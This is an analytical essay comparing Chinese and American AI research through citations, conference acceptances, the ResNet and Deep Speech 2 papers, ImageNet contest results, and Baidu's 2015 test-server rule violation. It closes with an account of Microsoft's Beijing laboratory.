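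Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the number they would expect without bias, which is the same as multiplying the country's total citations by one minus its home bias. China's total falls from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, which moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The American total falls from 81 million to about 68 million, so the ratio of American to Chinese citations rises from just under five to about seven.

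The adjustment assumes that home citations above the benchmark are no evidence of quality, which is too strong. If Chinese researchers lead a subject, other Chinese researchers working on it have good reason to cite them. Qiu and colleagues do have some evidence for discounting these citations, because in countries with strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the paper they cite. They mention personal loyalty and the power of senior scientists as possible causes in China but don't test either.

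In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) analyzed about 45 million publications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that China's home bias is no stronger than that of other major countries. To estimate how many home citations would occur by chance, they randomly shuffled the links between papers while keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations. They then divided the actual share of home citations by the expected share. China's ratio fell for about fifteen years but stayed above 1.

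The two studies disagree about the trend largely because Qiu and colleagues subtract China's share of the world's articles from the share of Chinese papers' citations that come from China, while Deng and colleagues divide the second share by the first. Suppose that a Chinese article is always five times as likely as a foreign article to cite a given Chinese paper. When Chinese articles make up 5 percent of the world's total, Chinese papers get about 21 percent of their citations from China. When they make up 25 percent, the figure is 62.5 percent. The difference rises from 16 to 37.5 percentage points, as in Qiu and colleagues' data, and the ratio falls from 4.2 to 2.5, as in Deng and colleagues'. Citation habits stay the same throughout this example, so neither trend is good evidence that Chinese researchers have become more or less biased.

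The same reasoning gives a fairer comparison between countries of different sizes. Qiu and colleagues' figures imply that a Chinese article was about 7.6 times as likely as a foreign one to cite a given Chinese paper. The corresponding figure for the United States is 2.2. China's home bias therefore looks much stronger than America's in these journals, contrary to Deng and colleagues' conclusion.

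Part of this gap may come from foreign researchers citing Chinese work too little. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that Chinese chemistry articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. After controlling for the quality of the research, the shortfall was still 28 percent. If American researchers neglect good Chinese papers, a measure that discounts citations from a paper's own country will underrate them.

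It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI, because *Paper tiger?* leaves out conference papers. Min and colleagues, who included them, found that at most half of the citations to Chinese AI papers came from abroad, compared with more than half for American ones. They suggest that this difference may reflect the size of the home audience rather than the quality of the papers.

CSET found that foreign citations to highly cited Chinese AI papers increased steadily during the 2010s. This is the best evidence that China's rise in AI citations didn't come only from Chinese researchers citing one another more. This home bias probably made China reach parity earlier than it would have on foreign citations alone, but Chinese papers were also becoming more influential abroad.

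Citations also don't show whether a paper changed the direction of research or only added to it. To measure this, Deng and colleagues look at whether later papers that cite a paper also cite its references. For a paper p and one of its references r, they calculate

d = (n_p − n_pr) / (n_p + n_pr + n_r)

where n_p later papers cite only p, n_r cite only r and n_pr cite both. If 60 later papers cite only p, 20 cite only r and 20 cite both, d is 0.4, which suggests that p has partly replaced the earlier work. Across all of science, Chinese papers have become nearly as likely as Western ones to replace the work they build on. Later papers still replace Chinese papers more readily than American ones, though that gap is shrinking.

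### Citations in the newest data

Papers need time to collect citations, so even data published in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe research up to 2024. China now leads in total citations. Stanford HAI credits it with 20.6 percent of all AI citations in 2024, compared with 19.5 percent for Europe and 12.6 percent for the United States. Ellis reports a Digital Science estimate that China received more than 40 percent of the world's "citation attention" in AI that year, but Digital Science counts far fewer papers as AI, so the two percentages aren't comparable. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* also finds that China has the largest share of high-impact AI papers, but treats this as a sign of influence rather than quality, since citations also depend on the size of a field and how visible its researchers are.

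The average American paper still receives about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. In Stanford HAI's data, each country's share of citations divided by its share of publications is 1.73 for the United States and 1.16 for China. The ratio between the two countries is close to the one in Min and colleagues' figures for 2017–2021, which suggests that China's gains since then have come mainly from publishing more. The comparison is rough because the country is unknown for many of the papers.

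American research also has a small lead in the most prestigious journals. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) describes a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and Nature Research Intelligence, part of the publisher Springer Nature. In 2024 the United States received 42.9 percent of the citations to AI papers in top journals and China received 40.2 percent. In 2020 the United States received twice as many as China.

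The gap has narrowed even faster among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Stanford HAI found 64 with American authors and 33 with Chinese authors in 2021, but 46 and 41 in 2024. It lists Hong Kong separately from China. Because the 2024 difference was only five papers, counting Hong Kong as Chinese, as Cady and Etzioni did, could put China ahead.

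## Who presented at the leading conferences

Citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect home bias. Selective conferences offer an earlier check, because reviewers judge papers before they are cited. In 2016 and 2017, China was almost level with the United States at AAAI, which covers all of AI, but far behind at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference called NIPS until 2018.

### Why acceptance is a stricter test

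A database search like the one behind the White House charts counts any indexed paper that contains the right words, however selective the journal that published it. A selective conference puts every submission through the same review process and rejects most of them. In 2016, NIPS accepted 568 of 2,406 papers and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 322 of 1,327, about 24 percent in each case, according to MIT's *Conference statistics*. NIPS had 3,400 reviewers that year, more than one for every submission (NIPS, 2016).

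The acceptance rate is a poor guide to how hard a conference is to get into, because it also depends on who submits. A conference that received 1,000 strong papers and accepted 300 would have a rate of 30 percent. One that received 300 strong papers and 1,700 weak ones and accepted 400 would have a lower rate, 20 percent, but it would have room for every strong paper and 100 weak ones.

Conferences also cover different fields. NIPS and ICML concentrate on machine learning, and CVPR and ICCV on computer vision, while AAAI takes papers from every branch of AI, including planning, logic and game theory. According to *第31回アメリカ人工知能学会報告*, a report by the Japan Science and Technology Agency on AAAI's 2017 meeting, only 21 percent of the posters and demonstrations there were about machine learning methods, while 16 percent were about game theory and economics and 6 percent about vision. A country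 can therefore do better at one conference than at another simply because more of its researchers work in the fields that conference covers.

### AAAI moves its 2017 meeting

In 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced that its next conference would be in New Orleans in late January 2017, which clashed with Chinese New Year. According to *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (The Atlantic, 2017), the organisers decided they couldn't hold the meeting without the Chinese researchers, so they held it a week later in San Francisco. "Nobody would have put AAAI on Christmas day," said the association's president, Subbarao Kambhampati.

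The move shows that the organisers expected many people from China, but it isn't evidence of how good their work was. Attendance rose from 1,289 in 2016 to 1,833 in 2017, and JST reports that about half the participants came from outside the United States, and half of those came from Asia. None of the 16 invited talks came from Asia, although the Chinese search company Baidu gave a keynote in a separate programme on AI in business. Organisers usually invite people with long-established reputations, so invited talks are likely to lag behind changes in who does the research.

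### Authors and papers at AAAI

*AI and International Trade*, by the University of Toronto economists Goldfarb and Trefler (2017), gives the best-known figures for AAAI. It counts every paper author at the 2012 and 2017 meetings by institution. The share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 10 percent to 23 percent, while the American share fell from 41 percent to 34 percent. (The paper's text gives 24 percent for China in 2017, but its table gives 23.) The table lists Hong Kong separately, and including it would raise China's share to about 13 percent in 2012 and 25 percent in 2017.

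China's share of participants rose by 13 percentage points, about twice as much as the American share fell. The shares of Canada, Israel, Australia and France also fell by two or three points each, though Goldfarb and Trefler note that Canada and Israel, like the United States, sent more participants than before.

Quartz reported that 23 percent of the authors were Chinese, but this figure is based on their affiliations and doesn't show where they came from.

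The Atlantic reported that researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of accepted papers at the same meeting. This and the author shares of 23 and 34 percent can both be true, because one is a count of papers and the other of authors. Suppose that 10 papers have lead authors in China, and each lists three people in China and one in the United States. Another 10 papers each have four authors, all in the United States. If each paper counts for its lead author's country, the two countries are level at 10 papers each. But there are 50 authors in the United States and 30 in China, a wider gap than Goldfarb and Trefler found. Longer author lists on American papers would have the same effect. Neither source says how AAAI credited joint papers, so this is only a possible explanation.

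"Nearly equal" may also have been a little generous. According to the slides AAAI showed at the opening session, which were JST's source, China accounted for 31 percent of submissions and the United States for 30 percent, but China was still slightly behind in acceptances.

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) gives exact numbers for the 2018 AAAI conference, which accepted 268 papers from the United States and 265 from China. The acceptance rate was 29 percent for American papers and 21 percent for Chinese ones, so China must have submitted about 1,260 papers and the United States about 920. At AAAI, then, China led by more than a third in submissions, but the two countries were nearly equal after review.

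### The gap at NIPS

China reportedly ranked fourth at NIPS in 2016 by the lead author's place of work, but third when every author is counted. *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, lists 1,019 authors in the United States, 166 in the United Kingdom, 104 in China and 96 in France. China had only eight more authors than France, so counting lead authors alone could easily reverse their order. The eight institutions with the most authors were all American.

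The pattern was similar in the site's *NIPS 2017 Venue Overview* and more extreme in its *ICML 2016 Venue Overview*, where China ranked fourth, behind France. The last column below gives the number of American authors per Chinese author.

| Conference | Authors in China | Authors in the US | US authors per Chinese author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | 48 | 619 | 12.9 |
| NIPS 2016 | 104 | 1,019 | 9.8 |
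| NIPS 2017 | 175 | 1,387 | 7.9 |
| AAAI 2017 | 23 percent | 34 percent | 1.5 |

The gap must have arisen mainly because Chinese researchers submitted far fewer papers to NIPS than American researchers did. The overall acceptance rate doesn't explain it, since AAAI also accepted 24 percent of its papers in 2017. NIPS reviewers may have been harder on Chinese papers than AAAI reviewers were, but this can't have been the main reason. If the two countries had submitted equal numbers of papers of similar length to NIPS in 2016, the American acceptance rate would have had to be almost ten times the Chinese one. At AAAI in 2018 it was only 1.4 times as high.

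Some Chinese researchers probably worked on applied subjects, which AAAI has more room for than NIPS. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, told The Atlantic that the cleverest ideas for changing network architectures were coming from the United States, while Chinese researchers were very good at taking up an idea and quickly publishing papers on its applications. His generalisation fits the numbers at NIPS reasonably well, though it had at least one big exception in ResNet, a new architecture that came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

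Counting presenters also misses people who followed the research closely but didn't present. After a meeting in Barcelona, where NIPS was held in 2016, Ng saw Chinese write-ups of the talks circulating right away but never found any in English. *China’s Artificial-Intelligence Boom* describes this as an asymmetry, because Chinese researchers usually read English and so had access to both literatures.

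In 2017, China appeared to have caught up with the United States at AAAI but to be a minor participant at NIPS. AAAI was the better guide to the size of the Chinese research community across all of AI, but NIPS better showed who was inventing new learning methods, which mattered more for later systems. NIPS poorly reflected work in computer vision, however, where much of the best Chinese research was.

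### Thirteen conferences together

Combining data from several conferences reduces the influence of any one conference's selection preferences. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that compared highly cited Chinese and American papers, also calculated each country's share of publications at 13 top AI conferences. China's share rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 percent to 51 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese publications therefore fell from about 4.2 to about 1.6.

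China was still well behind the United States at the leading conferences in 2019, the year it drew level in highly cited papers. The difference may be partly due to researchers favoring work from their own country, which raises citation counts but has less influence on whether reviewers accept a paper.

In an analysis of company research, CSET used a list of 13 conferences that includes AAAI, ICML, the vision conferences CVPR and ICCV, and meetings on information retrieval and the web. Large conferences count for more in a combined total, so if vision conferences grew faster than the others during the 2010s, China's combined share could have risen even if its share at each conference stayed the same. This is unlikely to explain most of an increase from 13 to 31 percent, especially since China's share at AAAI alone more than doubled between 2012 and 2017.

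### NeurIPS in 2025

By 2025, China had overtaken the United States at NeurIPS too. The Economist counted lead authors by where they worked and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. Each paper has one lead author, so papers with many authors don't count for more. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, according to KrASIA. If The Economist's count covers all the accepted papers, China had about 41 percent of the lead authors and the United States 34 percent.

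China's lead over the United States is larger among all authors than among lead authors. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States, a lead of 33 percent, compared with 19 percent for lead authors. Papers from China may have longer author lists, or researchers in China may more often be coauthors on papers led by researchers elsewhere.

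The number of NeurIPS authors in the United States grew about ninefold between 2016 and 2025, roughly in line with the number of accepted papers, while the number in China grew more than a hundredfold. Seven of the eight institutions with the most authors in 2025 were in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the other was Google.

The order of the leading institutions depends on the counting rule. Tsinghua University comes first in both Paper Copilot's list and one by AI World, a group affiliated with a European think tank, as reported by KrASIA. Peking University is second in Paper Copilot's list, but Google is second in AI World's. AI World counts an institution once for each paper it appears on, while Paper Copilot seems to count each author. Google therefore probably appeared on more papers than Peking University but had fewer authors on them.

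### ICLR in 2026

How papers are counted can still matter a lot at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which specialises in deep learning. In 2026 a chart of its accepted papers by institution went viral. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy produced it. Mainland China had about 44 percent of the papers from the top 50 institutions, and the United States had about 32 percent. Tsinghua ranked first with 332 papers, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each had roughly half as many as Tsinghua.

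The chart counts each paper once for every institution listed on it. If one paper comes from three Chinese universities and another from a single American one, China leads three to one, even though each country produced one paper. By Lopushanskyy's fractional count, which splits the credit for each paper, mainland China had 28.1 percent and the United States 28.3 percent.

Splitting credit probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 44 to 28 percent, because the first figure is a share of the top 50 institutions' total and the second appears to cover all institutions. Counting only the top 50 favours a country whose research is concentrated in a few very large institutions. Hong Kong's 7.7 percent is also a share of the top 50's total, so the social media users who added it to the mainland's 44 were wrong to conclude that China had contributed to more than half of all the papers at ICLR.

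Lopushanskyy's third ranking credits each paper to its lead author's institution. Tsinghua stays first but falls from 332 papers to 174, so researchers elsewhere led almost half of the papers with Tsinghua authors. The same four Chinese universities take the top four places.

ICLR was also far less exclusive in absolute terms than it had been ten years earlier. It accepted 80 papers in 2016 and 5,343 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, although the acceptance rate fell only from 30 to 27 percent. The nearest equivalent to the old level of exclusivity is now an oral presentation, which went to 223 papers in 2026. The United States still leads among these. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) gives Chinese institutions about 40 percent of author affiliations on posters and 30 percent on oral papers, and says that the American shares are the reverse. American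 work was therefore almost 1.8 times as likely as Chinese work to get an oral presentation instead of a poster. (Despite the title, 40 percent is not most of the papers.)

The United States was also "firmly ahead" in best-paper awards in the 2010s, according to a 2019 study by Cady and Etzioni. They considered the committees' choices somewhat idiosyncratic, however, and noted that Chinese authors had won at AAAI in 2012 and at CVPR in 2017. At NeurIPS in 2025, a researcher on the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, led one of the top papers.

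## Landmark systems and contests

The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* listed six milestones at which AI first outperformed people: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. The plan cites ResNet, a network from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for image recognition, and Deep Speech 2, from the Chinese search company Baidu, for speech recognition. Both 2015 milestones therefore had a connection to China, when researchers in China were still a small minority at NIPS.

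### ResNet

AlexNet had eight layers of weights in 2012, and by 2015 the leading image networks had between 16 and 30. Beyond a certain point, adding layers made networks worse, even though it should have helped. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed this with two ordinary ("plain") networks of 18 and 34 layers. The 34-layer network's first guess was wrong for 28.5 percent of the ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 27.9 percent for the 18-layer one.

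The 34-layer network made more mistakes than the 18-layer one on the training pictures as well as on new ones. Overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training pictures and then does badly on new ones, therefore doesn't explain the result. The result is strange because a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist. Someone could copy the 18 trained layers and set the other 16 to pass their input through unchanged. The training program didn't find this solution or anything as good.

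Very deep networks had failed in the past because the error signal from backpropagation shrank to almost nothing before it reached the early layers. Kaiming He and colleagues checked for this and found that the signal was not shrinking this way. Training for three times as long didn't help. They guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish the cause.

Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

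y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers compute and y is what they pass on. If the ideal output is H(x), the layers only have to learn the difference, or residual, H(x) − x. Suppose one number in the input is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2. The layers in a plain group have to produce 5.2, while those in a residual group only have to produce 0.2, which is then added to the 5. If all the weights are zero, the plain group outputs 0, but the residual group still outputs 5. Extra layers can therefore easily learn to leave the input unchanged, which makes them much less likely to do harm.

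The addition needs no extra weights, so He and colleagues could compare networks of the same size with and without it. The addition reduced the 34-layer network's error from 28.5 to 25.0 percent and made almost no difference to the 18-layer network. They also found that layers in trained residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than layers in plain ones, which fits the idea that each group of layers makes a small correction.

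The deepest network they entered in the ImageNet challenge had 152 layers. They limited the computation by having each group of layers reduce the number of channels (the separate grids of numbers that a layer passes on), apply its filters to the smaller set and then restore the original number. The network needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per picture, fewer than the 15.3 billion for Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network from the year before. Its top-5 error was 4.49 percent on the validation pictures, and a combination of six residual networks had a top-5 error of 3.57 percent on the test pictures.

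Adding layers did not always improve accuracy. On a small set of tiny images, a 1,202-layer residual network had a training error below 0.1 percent but misclassified 7.93 percent of new images, compared with 6.43 percent for a 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the larger network's higher error to overfitting.

Other programs beat the rough human error of 5 percent on ImageNet before ResNet did. The four researchers who built ResNet had reached 4.94 percent earlier in 2015, and a team at Google had reached 4.82 percent. The White House plan's date is right, but ResNet is important because it made very deep networks trainable.

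ResNet is now the most-cited paper of the twenty-first century, according to a Nature analysis by Pearson, Ledford and colleagues (2025), *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*. Its citation count ranges from 103,756 to 254,074, depending on the database (Slashdot, *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*). AlexNet is eighth on the same list (University of Toronto, *Four papers authored by U of T scholars among the 25 most cited*). Among papers of any age, Nature puts ResNet fifth by its median rank in three databases. Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that it could be first within five years.

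The ranking reflects usefulness more than depth of discovery, since most of the listed papers describe methods or software that researchers cite whenever they use them. But ResNet is useful. According to Nature, it was the most-cited reference in papers published in 2023, eight years after it appeared. Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, add the input of each main component to its output, as ResNet does.

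### Deep Speech 2

Most speech recognisers of the early 2010s were chains of separately built parts, including a model of sounds and a pronunciation dictionary. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) replaced most of the chain with one neural network. Its input is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the strength of each pitch at each moment. Convolutional layers pick out local patterns, and recurrent layers add context by carrying information from one moment to the next. At each time step, the last layer gives a probability to every character and to a "blank", which means that no new character starts there. The best English version had 11 layers and about 100 million weights.

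Recordings usually come with a transcript, but nobody has marked the fraction of a second in which each letter occurs. Amodei and colleagues dealt with this by using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Alex Graves and colleagues had published in 2006. To turn the network's output into text, the program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. If a recording has three time steps and the transcript is "hi", five sequences give the right text: h-h-i, h-i-i, blank-h-i, h-blank-i and h-i-blank. CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them, and training minimises the loss

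L = −log Σ Π p(ℓₜ | x)

where x is the recording, the sum runs over every sequence ℓ that gives the right text, and the product runs over the time steps t. If an untrained network gives "h", "i" and the blank a probability of one third each at every step, each sequence has a probability of 1/27. The total is 5/27 and the loss is about 1.69. Training then reduces the loss by making some of the five sequences more likely, and nobody has to say which.

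The same design worked for English and Mandarin, though Amodei and colleagues trained a separate network for each. The Mandarin network output about 6,000 characters instead of the letters of the alphabet, and the team did not have to model tones explicitly. Baidu supplied 8,600 of the 11,940 hours of English training speech and all 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Increasing the English training speech from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut the word error rate on one test from 13.8 percent to 8.5 percent. Training a model on one graphics chip would have taken three to six weeks, so the team used 8 or 16 chips and finished in three to five days.

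A separate language model, trained only on text, helped the network choose between likely transcriptions. In one comparison, adding the language model reduced the English error rate from 14.9 to 9.5 percent and the Mandarin rate from 7.6 to 5.8 percent.

To compare the system with people, Amodei and colleagues paid online workers to transcribe the English tests. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the more accurate transcript counted. The error rates below are percentages of words for English and of characters for Mandarin.

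| Test | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| English news, read aloud (1992 test set) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| English news, read aloud (1993 test set) | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| English audiobooks, clearer recordings | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| English audiobooks, harder recordings | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| English, American and Canadian accents | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| English, Indian accents | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| English, recorded in noisy places | 21.8 | 11.8 |
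| Mandarin voice queries, against five people working together | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Mandarin voice queries, against one person | 5.7 | 9.7 |

The White House plan's claim that AI had surpassed people at speech recognition was therefore too broad. The system was better than the online workers at clear English read aloud, but in noisy places it made almost twice as many mistakes as they did. The Mandarin comparison with five people used only 100 clips. If these were as long as the average training clip, they contained about ten characters each, and the system's lead was about three characters in total. Its lead over a single person was much larger, and that comparison used 250 clips.

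### Which country gets the credit

He and colleagues were four Chinese researchers at an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Deep Speech 2 came from a Chinese company, but its 34 authors worked under the name of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab in California. The alphabetical list of authors begins with Dario Amodei, who now runs the American AI company Anthropic. Whether each paper is a Chinese result depends on the rule:

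| Rule | ResNet | Deep Speech 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the laboratory was | China | United States |
| Where the company has its headquarters | United States | China |
| Web address, as in Cady and Etzioni's count | United States | United States |
| Where the authors came from | China | Several countries |

Even the first rule can fail. The ResNet paper lists its authors' affiliation as "Microsoft Research", without a city, so a database that located papers by company headquarters would credit it to the United States.

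ResNet is good evidence that researchers in Beijing could do work of the highest quality by 2015, regardless of who employed them. Deep Speech 2 is much weaker evidence of this, but it does show that a Chinese company could hire a leading team in California and supply it with data. Its Mandarin version depended on recordings that few organisations outside China could have collected, and Baidu's speech technology group helped prepare the data.

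Neither country had exclusive use of the results, because both teams published their methods. Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that anyone could build a residual network with ordinary software such as Caffe. The company's nationality would have mattered much more if it had kept the method secret.

### The ImageNet winners of 2015 to 2017

ResNet was part of a run of wins by teams from China in the ImageNet challenge. The table shows the winners among entries that used only the organisers' training data.

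| Task | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object (top-5 error) | MSRA, 3.57% | Trimps-Soushen, 2.99% | WMW, 2.25% |
| Naming and locating it (error) | MSRA, 9.0% | Trimps-Soushen, 7.7% | NUS-Qihoo, 6.2% |
| Finding every object in a picture | MSRA | CUImage | BDAT |
| Finding objects in video | CUVideo | NUIST | IC&USYD |
| Naming the type of scene | WM | Hikvision | Not held |

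MSRA is Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and CUImage and CUVideo are teams from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. NUIST is a university in Nanjing, and Hikvision is a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Trimps is the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. Teams from mainland China or Hong Kong therefore won every task in 2016.

The 2017 winners are harder to assign to one country. WMW's members worked at Momenta, a self-driving company in Beijing, and at Oxford. NUS-Qihoo combined the National University of Singapore with a Chinese internet company, and BDAT combined the university in Nanjing with Imperial College London. IC&USYD came from Imperial College and the University of Sydney. An earlier mixed team, Amax, from Sydney and Nanjing, won object detection and video detection in 2015 among entries that used extra training data, according to ImageNet's official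 results.

Some of the wins were extremely narrow. In 2015, MSRA beat the next team at naming objects by 0.014 percentage points, or about 14 of the 100,000 test pictures. In ImageNet's 2016 results, Trimps-Soushen led by about 40 pictures. Leads this small could easily be luck. But MSRA also had two leads in 2015 that were far too large to be luck. It was first in 194 of the 200 categories for finding every object in a picture, and its error at locating objects was 9.0 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for the runner-up.

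Winners' announcements could make a lead look larger than it was. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that its video team had scored 67.8 percent in 2015 and the runner-up 35.9 percent. The score, mean average precision, measures how well a program finds the right objects without false alarms. But the organisers ranked teams by the number of categories they won, and a team that scored 51.5 percent ranked below the runner-up because it won none.

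American companies may also have lost interest in the contest. Google had won in 2014, but neither Google nor Microsoft appears under its own name in the 2016 ranking for naming objects. Facebook came second with a team that included ResNet's lead author, Kaiming He, who had moved there from Beijing.

Several of the Chinese teams had a practical interest in surveillance. Trimps (2016) ended its slides on its 2015 entries by announcing a video analysis contest intended to help with police work. Hikvision named face and licence plate recognition among the uses of its contest results. IPVM's *Hikvision's ImageNet Win Analyzed* called the win a good marketing move that proved little about the company's technology. It pointed out that a fixed camera always faces the same scene, so a program that names scenes is of little use there.

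### Baidu's 200 submissions

Between the yearly contests, researchers could send results to the ImageNet test server, which scored them against labels that only the organisers had. The limit was two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced in June that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions from 28 November 2014 to 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March.

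The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with others' and asked Baidu not to enter the contest or use the server for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu then dismissed Wu, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. His denial is hard to reconcile with the published limit and the number of accounts.

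Repeated testing inflates a score because every test result includes some luck. Suppose 200 versions of a program all have a true error of 4.6 percent. On 100,000 pictures, chance alone spreads their measured errors with a standard deviation of

√(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 200 will look about 0.18 points better than it is. Versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. But small differences mattered in this contest. Baidu had announced an error of 4.58 percent, only 0.24 points better than Google's.

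Picking the luckiest version explains little of the harm from breaking the limit, since the best of the 48 permitted submissions would already look about 0.15 points better than it was. The organisers' other concern was probably more serious. A team that sees its test score after every change can keep the changes that raise the score and build on them. Some of those changes help only on these particular pictures, and their effects can add up from one round to the next, so the test pictures become part of the training process. In Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015), Matthew Zeiler, head of the AI company Clarifai, says organisers limit access to the test set for this reason.

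The affair is a reason to distrust the error rate Wu's team announced, but not the ImageNet wins of other Chinese teams. Baidu's speech group in California was separate from his, and MSRA achieved its result in the official contest that autumn, which limited each team to five entries per task.

### Original ideas and applications

In early 2017, Andrew Ng said that the "very clever ideas" for changing network architecture came from the United States, a mild version of the common charge that Chinese researchers mostly applied ideas from elsewhere. He also thought that Chinese work got too little attention. In *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, he points out that Baidu had introduced translation with neural networks and surpassed people at speech recognition before American companies did the same with much more publicity. Ng had an interest in saying so because he was Baidu's chief scientist.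 He ran its AI research from Sunnyvale, California, and Baidu's best-known speech system came from that operation, so it is an awkward example of research in China.

Some of the contest results support the charge. The blogger umbum, in *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법*, reproduces Trimps-Soushen's description of its 2016 entry. The team combined several existing designs, including Google's Inception networks and ResNet, and averaged their predictions in various ways. Combining them took skill but didn't produce a new architecture. Deep Speech 2 also used a training method developed by Graves and colleagues, and many of its own contributions were engineering, such as faster training on many chips at once.

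ResNet is the main evidence to the contrary, and teams outside China soon built on it. A University of Tokyo team used residual networks in the 2016 contest, and Facebook's runner-up, ResNeXt, was a variant of ResNet.

A sceptic could reply that ResNet had a predecessor too. In May 2015, seven months before ResNet appeared, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland published highway networks, which compute

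y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

Here T(x) is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. When the gate is 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged, and when it is 1, none of the input gets through directly. Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work. They argued that their version needs no extra weights and never blocks the input, and that highway networks hadn't become more accurate at depths of over 100 layers. So ResNet simplified an existing idea and made it work at far greater depth. That is a real advance, and few famous architectures would pass a stricter test of originality, since even AlexNet was largely a combination of older parts.

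By 2017, ResNet was no longer the only exception to Ng's generalisation. Dahua Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented a new design, PolyNet, at the 2016 contest workshop, according to ImageNet (2016). WMW, the 2017 winner at naming objects, introduced a small side network that multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1, so that useful channels count for more. The generalisation was probably still fair on average, but it was becoming out of date.

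Chinese laboratories now do prominent work on the architecture of language models. One of the four best papers at NeurIPS in 2025, from a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group, was about attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others. The team added a gate after attention that multiplies its output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. They compared more than 30 variants, using models with up to 15 billion weights and up to 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The gate consistently improved performance and made training more stable, and Alibaba uses it in its Qwen3-Next models. The team traces gating back to earlier designs, including highway networks.

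One of the three runners-up, from Tsinghua University, questioned a basic assumption about training rather than applying someone else's idea. Many researchers thought that rewarding language models for correct answers taught them new ways to reason. The Tsinghua team found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. The training had mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

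However, awards can only go to published research. The selection committee quoted by NeurIPS (2025) praised the Alibaba team for sharing results that required industrial computing power when laboratories were becoming less open about language models. The leading American companies now reveal little about the architecture of their best models, so published papers probably understate how much original work these companies do.

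## Laboratories, companies and state programmes

ResNet and Deep Speech 2 came from company laboratories, but universities write most of China's research papers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) puts their share of China's Web of Science papers at 83 percent across all fields. Companies contributed more to training researchers than to the number of papers, and they gave academic groups data and scholarships.

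### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

In November 1998, Microsoft announced a Beijing laboratory headed by Kai-Fu Lee (Microsoft, 1998). It had five employees, and the company planned to expand it to 100 and spend about $80 million over six years. Lee's team concentrated on speech, vision, graphics and language, most of which deep learning later transformed. The laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, became the company's largest outside the United States. Eric Chang, a senior director there, told Microsoft's news service that the company paid for all of the laboratory's research, while many professors he knew spent half their time writing grant proposals.

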